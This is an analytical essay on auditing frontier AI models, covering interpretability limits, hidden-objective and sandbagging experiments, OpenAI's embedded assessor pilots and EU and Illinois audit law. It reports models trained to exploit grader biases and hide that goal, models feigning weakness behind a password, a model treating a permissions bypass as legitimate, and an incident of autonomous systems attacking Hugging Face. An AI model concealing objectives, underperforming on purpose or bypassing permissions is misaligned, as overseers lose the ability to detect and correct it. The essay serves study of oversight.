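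The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript and needed the causal link between them. When a change did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included that link in only 0.6% of cases.

This weakens some statements in developers' safety reports. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues quote a recent system card's claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, and a tool that reads activations provides limited evidence for that. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive and ideally confirming them by experiment. They add that the tools may work better on the behaviours in system cards, which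 are more complex than those they studied. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the tools' failure.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) questions whether features are stable enough to rely on. Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that would change the 20 most active features in models from five families, all with about two billion weights or fewer. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same on average, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When an AI model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 stayed the same. In one example, a rewording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on the features would have passed a dangerous request.

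Some of these changes may have been real changes in the model's calculation, because replacing one word also changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Larger models may be steadier, but an auditor who bases a finding on features should still check that it holds across several rewordings.

### The hidden-objective experiment

A fair test of an auditing method needs a model with a known problem. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues made such a model and asked teams of researchers to find the problem. Lindsey and colleagues summarise its training.

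The hidden objective was to exploit faults in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from texts about a fictional Oxford study, which listed the graders' supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on only some of these biases. It increasingly acted on the others too, so it had apparently learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from the graders. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its objective when asked.

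*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model with circuit tracing. They found a feature for the graders' biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they gave the model the same sentences without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would begin the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%, which is good evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour. But the researchers already knew the model's objective, so their result does not show how easily an auditor would have found it.

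Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the investigation to AI agents, which can repeat it many times because each run starts with no knowledge of the answer. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agents, so the agents may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

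### How much came from the weights and how much from the data

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to success. The experiment therefore does not separate the value of having the weights from the value of having the data.

The training data was probably more revealing than it would be in a real audit. It contained texts that described the graders' biases, so a search for something like chocolate in recipes could find the explanation directly. If a model picked up an objective by accident while its developer was rewarding it for good answers, there might be no such text to find.

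Analysing the weights also depended partly on the data. Lindsey and colleagues could tell what their main feature represented because, in ordinary text, it was active almost only where the fictional study or its biases came up. They had also trained their replacement network on data that included those texts. An auditor with only the weights might have noticed that a feature was active in every conversation but not known what it meant.

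A later result suggests that a model's internals are useful even without its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) describes agents that used the paper's new tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Without the training data, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Noqta, compared with less than 3% for agents using other methods. That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time.

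### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to test auditing tools, because a single model is a narrow basis for judging such tools. They trained each model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety, and then trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if the hidden behaviour was among its ten guesses.

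| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another AI model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
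| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals, but they need control over the exact text that the model receives, which ordinary chat services often don't allow. An auditor might therefore gain more from a less restricted API than from the weights, and providing one would be a much smaller concession for the developer.

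White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. When this training was stronger, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. The agent found their hidden behaviour in 22.2% of investigations, averaged across all the tools, and no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat.

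The agent caused some of the failures. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model less capable than newer ones, so a current agent would probably make better use of the same evidence. None of the tools searched training data, which had been very useful in the earlier experiment.

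An auditor can also use the weights without trying to understand them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hid an ability by deliberately performing badly. The models evaded black-box detection by imitating weaker models. Tools that read the models' internals looked promising, but the investigators had trouble interpreting and validating the results. Training the models a little further did work, and a single correct example from the same kind of task was enough to bring out the full hidden ability in every model. The researchers warn that real cases may be harder, because their models hid the ability behind a password. Still, the result is a good reason to let auditors retrain a copy of a model as well as inspect it.

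### What a developer can write down

Nobody can write a specification of a model's behaviour, but a developer can document a great deal about how it made and tested the model.

| Subject | What the developer can document | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, size, languages, subjects and filtering | What the model learned from the data |
| Training interventions | Each stage of training and what it was meant to achieve | Side effects, such as acting on biases that the training never rewarded |
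| Test results | Scores, with the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | Behaviour on other inputs |
| System prompts | The full text of the hidden instructions | How reliably the model follows them |
| Known failures | Incidents, successful jailbreaks and attempted fixes | Failures that nobody has found |

The developer already has most of this information or could collect it, so the software precedents on disclosure apply most directly here. As with Microsoft's protocols, an outsider can ask for the documents, check them for gaps and send them back.

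Companies publish much less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The comparison is rough because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among seven middle-scoring companies that averaged 36.

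Companies disclosed little about their training data, which was among the least disclosed subjects, along with computing power and how people use the models after release. Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap can make a model look more capable than it is, since the model may have seen the answers.

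IBM's score suggests that developers leave many of these gaps by choice. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy, and it has less to lose by revealing its methods than a company competing to build the most capable model. The index also covers only public information, and an auditor may see more under a confidentiality agreement.

### Evidence for particular claims

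One could argue that the lack of a specification hardly matters, because an audit checks particular claims. Compaq likewise needed only a computer that ran popular programs, not a complete description of the IBM PC.

This argument is right for many claims, which an auditor can check without an explanation of how the model works. If a developer says it removed certain documents from its training data, an auditor can search the data. A single demonstration can prove that a model can carry out a particular attack. An auditor can also estimate how often a safeguard fails on a defined set of requests by testing a random sample of them.

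Claims that something is absent are harder to check. A developer may say that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, or that it has no hidden objective. Retraining a copy of the model is a reasonable test of the first claim, given the sandbagging results, but no comparably strong test exists for the second. Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a replacement network does not show that the original model has none, because the two may calculate the same answers in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that a clean result from their method would be only very modest evidence against a model being dangerous.

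The AuditBench figures give a rough idea of how modestly a clean report lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 50% before the audit, and that the auditor never reports a behaviour that isn't there. If the auditor's method finds real ones 58% of the time, as the best tool did, a clean report lowers the chance to about 30%. If it finds them 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 44%. AuditBench agents also knew there was a hidden behaviour to find and had ten guesses, so a real audit could do worse.

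Several independent methods would give a stronger result than one, provided they did not all miss the same things. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors who report that something is absent should also report how often the same methods succeed on models where researchers have deliberately hidden a similar problem, so that readers can tell a thorough search from a weak one.

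## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic: access on the developer's terms

An auditor who wants a model's training data, earlier checkpoints or records of its misbehaviour has to get them from the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed, without an order from a court or regulator, to admit embedded assessors from four outside organisations. Embedded assessors are evaluators who work inside a developer's offices and systems for a set period. OpenAI decides which material they see and limits what they can publish, so this is discretionary disclosure, like the technical data that a software owner chooses to offer its rivals.

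### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Developers use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness, which makes testing more difficult.

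Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, because evaluators can't prevent an accident that happens before they receive the model.

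OpenAI had already gone somewhat further than final-version testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators of GPT-5 received early checkpoints and, when their tests required them, versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's raw reasoning. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst misuse that retraining could enable. The reviewers did not repeat the experiments, which needed equipment that few organisations have. OpenAI changed its method on their advice and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

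METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, obtained broader information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer shared its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

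### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, the leaders of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies have committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic made its pledge first. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September.

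"Employee-like" access, taken literally, is a demanding standard, because an employee can read internal messages, come across documents that nobody thought to mention, and ask a colleague what they mean.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published more specific expectations for safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered four areas and seven principles, and that the company wanted time to fix any problems found before publication.

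Apollo published its own criteria on 30 September. It proposed that each assessment should try to verify or refute particular safety claims by the developer. It also warned that embedded evaluation might not amount to much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the developer's decisions. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that it thought a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developer uses to align and control it:

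1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning about it.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its pledge. They feared that it would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, and that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. The letter gives their side of a disputed dismissal, but it shows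 how much an outside investigation can depend on employees whose jobs are insecure.

OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage: selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, behaviour that the monitors flagged, and researchers who can explain them |
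| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that its tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting faults in how training scores a model) | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe |
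| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal about problems during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because auditors report their conclusions to people outside the company. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

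Apollo's announced terms come closest to AAL-2 on the scale of assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. AAL-2 involves months of work, parts of the training data and staff interviews. Transluce's pilot is nearer to AAL-1, though it also includes some internal records.

### The terms side by side

Transluce has six weeks on site, starting in early December. Apollo announced a team of six for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, gives the most detailed account of the conditions. The table compares Transluce's conditions with Apollo's and with the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025.

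| Term | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Transluce, 2026 | Apollo Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | OpenAI must approve each publication in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Unreleased models | The models, their outputs and results obtained from them are confidential | Transluce may test at least one but may not publish results about it | OpenAI promised access to selected unreleased models |
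| Conditions of the work | Confidential | Transluce may publish them, with what it asked for and what OpenAI refused | Apollo may publish them and explain how they limited its conclusions |

The change in the last row is an improvement. Under the 2025 wording, an evaluator had to keep even the terms of its contract secret, so readers could not tell what the evaluator had been unable to examine. Apollo Research calls the new permission "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

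**Staff and payment.** OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, and some declined. OpenAI said that payment never depended on the results. Refusing money removes one source of pressure, but Transluce could still worry about being invited back, because it hopes for a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027 and OpenAI has not yet settled the details with it.

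**Contact with employees.** Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

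Under another rule, Apollo cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks during training. Before publishing this, Apollo must either get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation or establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor.

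The rule has some merit, because people misremember things over lunch and a company that formally confirms a fact can be held to it. But OpenAI also owns the logs that might settle the matter, so Apollo may need its cooperation even without the rule.

The list of approved employees lets OpenAI choose whom the assessors hear. But employees on the list at least know that they are allowed to talk to the assessors, and Korbak and his colleagues had asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

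OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Non-public information could include almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

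This comes fairly close to a clean-room information barrier, but the committee, although independent of OpenAI's managers, is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss one case of deception in ten on a released model and four in ten on a newer model that only employees can use. Transluce could publish only the first figure. Yet evaluators asked for access inside the companies partly because the worst problems may arise before release.

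The 2025 excerpts suggest a partial remedy. They count a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, so an evaluator could wait for the release and then ask for approval. Waiting would not help with checkpoints that OpenAI never releases, and those may contain the best evidence of how a problem developed.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the assessment's scope to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

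*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen replied by calling the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give. He was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the discussions. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it. Nightingale disagreed in a memo, writing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks.

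Meinke wrote about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, so both could be right about what Apollo can see now if OpenAI intends to widen the access later. OpenAI offered "selected" models and "relevant" data in its announcement without saying who would do the selecting, which left it wide discretion over what to share. Still, the first stage was supposed to include several models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Access to one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with that, so if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo has the better case.

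A narrow scope can be adequate for a narrow question. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, but it examines only what went wrong in that run. Apollo's four claims are much broader. Records from part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but they could not rule out that the rest did, and they would contain nothing about how employees later used the model. Nightingale concluded that the access was insufficient to assess the claims. If nothing changes, Apollo will have to replace the four claims with a much narrower one or report that it could not reach a conclusion.

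Apollo's right to discuss its conditions did let the public learn of the problem within weeks. Under the 2025 wording, Meinke's post could have breached the contract. But Chen's response shows that using this right can annoy the company whose cooperation Apollo needs for the rest of the pilot. The committee that monitored Microsoft, by contrast, had wide access but no right to speak publicly.

### What inside access has produced

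METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an early example of such work. Korbak and colleagues describe it as unprecedented and say that OpenAI developed its internal policies while the investigation was under way. They count it among their proudest achievements at the company and credit it with helping to alert the world to the state of frontier AI. Altman made his pledge after details of the incident had become public, so the investigation may have helped create the pressure for more access, though Anthropic's pledge also gave OpenAI a reason to act.

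In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. NPR reports that the finding that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up model development raised concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, and led to calls for regulation. Nobody could have reached such a finding through an API alone, because the speed-up depends on how Anthropic's staff use the models and how long the same work would take them without AI.

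In a third case, Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Researchers need checkpoints from more than one stage of training to see such a change, and customers don't get those. The result was unflattering to OpenAI, so a company that controls access does not necessarily suppress bad news.

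However, readers cannot tell how often this happens, because they see only the findings that survived review. Nolan (2026) argued in October, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The November agreements change this slightly. OpenAI can still keep a fact out of a report, but Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions.

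### The four complaints about owner-supplied data

Software rivals complained that owners chose what to release, attached conditions to the release, passed on their products' faults, and then found those faults hard to fix. The pilots raise all four problems in somewhat different forms.

The clearest parallel is the developer's control over content and timing. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and the answers, which could have an effect similar to the public counts of errors in Microsoft's documentation if people notice. The pilots' timing rules are less favourable to outsiders than the Microsoft settlement's, because the settlement set deadlines for Microsoft, while the pilots require the assessor to wait before publishing.

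A short wait makes sense for a finding that would help attackers, such as a reliable way past a safeguard. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are poor. Long waits would also mean reporting on models that OpenAI had already replaced. This is less of a problem for Transluce, which studies the tests, because a company may keep using the same tests after it replaces the model.

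The assessors pay no royalties, and the developer instead gives them money or computing time. Restrictions on what they can say are their equivalent of an expensive licence. Competitors who paid Microsoft could at least ship a product, but an assessor's product is the public report, and an assessor who accepts a ban on discussing internal-only models gives up part of it.

A subtler problem is that assessors can inherit the faults of the developer's monitoring. If OpenAI's monitor overlooked an episode, a list of flagged behaviour will not include it, and an assessor who relies on the list will miss it too. METR's terms deal with this best, because they let it search the training transcripts for failures that the monitors missed. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models it has, and it came to examine the quality of OpenAI's tests.

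The last complaint is that these first agreements could set a weak precedent. OpenAI says it wants to share what it learns and help establish best practices for the industry. If other developers copy the agreements, the lack of access to internal messages and the omission of internal-only models could become normal, and later assessors would find it harder to ask for more. Transluce has reduced that risk by stating that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

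### Secrets, security and missing standards

OpenAI's concern about trade secrets is legitimate. Embedded assessors may see unreleased models and training data, and METR has also assessed Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI's position in 2025 was that it could share such material only under non-disclosure agreements. Its protocols for the new pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, as Microsoft's settlement did.

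These concerns justify deleting a training recipe from a report, but they are a weaker reason to withhold a failure rate, which reveals little about how OpenAI built the model. Publishing the failure rate might reveal that a more capable model exists, but that secret quickly loses its value. Under one of the 2025 excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A limit of a few months would suit safety test results better, since few people will still be using a frontier model two years later.

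Security is a better argument for controlling where assessors work than for restricting what they read. OpenAI gives Transluce devices and a workspace on site, which makes it harder to take copies of anything off site. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing key safety claims.

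Whether to give assessors access to Slack is a harder question than Von Arx's criticism suggests. A company's messages include personal, legal and customer matters unrelated to safety, and OpenAI has less control over a visitor than over an employee. But internal messages can be the best evidence of intent, as they were for Microsoft's AARD code. An assessor checking whether training rewarded subversion may want to know whether anyone noticed a problem and what they decided to do. OpenAI could give assessors access to only the channels where staff discuss the relevant training run and its monitoring, along with a record of any messages it removed.

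OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. That explains why the first contracts differ and why some terms may be clumsy, but not why the access is narrower than Altman promised, since a company can give more access than a standard requires. A standard would mainly help the assessors, who could cite agreed terms when OpenAI refused a request. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluators.

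Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as valuable work by credible organisations that OpenAI let in voluntarily, but insists that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. According to Faisal, however, OpenAI has also resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. That argument works only if assessors can obtain records that OpenAI would rather not show them. At present, Transluce's last formal appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

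## Laws, accords and standards that would require access

OpenAI can end its pilots whenever it wants. A law can take away that choice, and the European Union has had such a law in force since August 2026. In the US, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors starting in 2028, and six companies have each promised the White House to hire one by 31 December 2026.

### The European Union's power to evaluate a model

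Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that the developer of a general-purpose AI model hand over the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, along with any other information the Commission needs to check whether the developer is complying. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can ask it to make such a demand.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself when the documents don't settle whether a developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act uses that term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission's AI Office carries out the evaluation, or the Commission appoints outside experts who are independent of AI developers. The developer must provide access through an API or other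 appropriate technical means, including source code.

Article 92 does not mention weights. Source code is a poor substitute for them, because the code that trains and runs a model reveals little about what the model learned. The article's phrase "other appropriate means" is probably broad enough to cover white-box access, but a developer could dispute that, as Microsoft disputed what "complete and accurate" documentation meant.

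A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Act does not provide for daily fines like those Microsoft accrued while its documents stayed inadequate.

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This delay matters little for frontier models, since developers will have replaced nearly all of the 2025 ones by then.

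These articles give the Commission the kind of explicit authority it lacked in the Microsoft case. Only the Commission holds this new power, so METR or Apollo could use it only if the Commission appointed them. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets in whatever it receives.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI. Where appropriate, that access includes internal components of the model and versions without safeguards.

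The Code exempts a signatory from using an external evaluator if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exemption makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but the developer is the first to judge who is qualified.

The Code also doesn't specify how much access is "appropriate". According to Charnock and colleagues, the word may mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose three Access Levels (ALs), which they believe match these phrases. The table combines their definitions with details from Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the levels.

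| Level | What the evaluator gets | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and refusals; basic documents | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, some activations and the ability to train the model further; details of training, safeguards and internal test results | "The state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
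| AL3 | Weights, all activations and training data; comprehensive documents | "More innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The two papers differ on which level of access includes a model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with black-box access sometimes see it, while Hurel and colleagues place the raw reasoning at AL2. Now that developers hide the reasoning from ordinary customers, an agreement that promises only "AL1 access" should specify whether that includes the reasoning.

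The Code has a more serious weakness. If the three phrases are alternatives, a developer can choose the first and argue that black-box access is enough for any model. Charnock and colleagues suggest when each level might be appropriate, but developers don't have to follow their suggestions. The levels would be more useful if the AI Office adopted them and said which releases need AL2.

Rules that require access also need to set a minimum evaluation time, because an evaluator who has the weights for four days might well learn less than one who has API access for two months. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer assessments can take more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design their own tests and repeat any that go wrong.

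### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Frontier AI laws in California and New York, like parts of the EU's AI Act, generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois added independent verification when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and a model trained more efficiently could fall below it regardless of its capability.

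From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Every year they must also hire an independent third party to audit whether they have complied with the law. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

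A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage says that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

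The text does not explicitly allow the auditor to query or examine a model. An auditor could argue that this access is reasonably necessary, but the audit is about compliance, much of which can be checked from documents. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons by asking it 200 questions. The auditor can confirm that the developer asked the questions and recorded the answers. Even if the questions were too easy, the developer may have followed its framework, and the auditor may have nothing to report.

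Whether a company followed its framework is a much narrower question than whether its model is safe, but an auditor can answer it by comparing the written framework with what the company did. The law also requires the audit report to assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs. A weak framework would at least be public, so outsiders could criticise it.

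Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, which is better than silent deletion. But the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, and the text gives them no clear right to the full one. If a developer removed an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, officials might have only the developer's description of the redaction to judge it by.

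Other provisions partly make up for this. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report violations. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could cover the internal-only models that Transluce may test but not write about.

The penalties are small. Levi and colleagues give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it would be trivial, so most of the deterrence may have to come from the embarrassment of a bad report.

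California and Virginia have started with the question of who may act as an auditor. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an account by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two California measures. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

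As the group describes them, none of these measures requires a developer to have an audit. A register could keep out incompetent firms, but if California defines an audit broadly, the register might also stop academics and volunteers who test models without pay.

### Two bills in Congress and an accord

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI audits. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes the main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government more access by placing its evaluators inside AI companies. Most of that act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became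 law. Neither bill would override stronger state laws.

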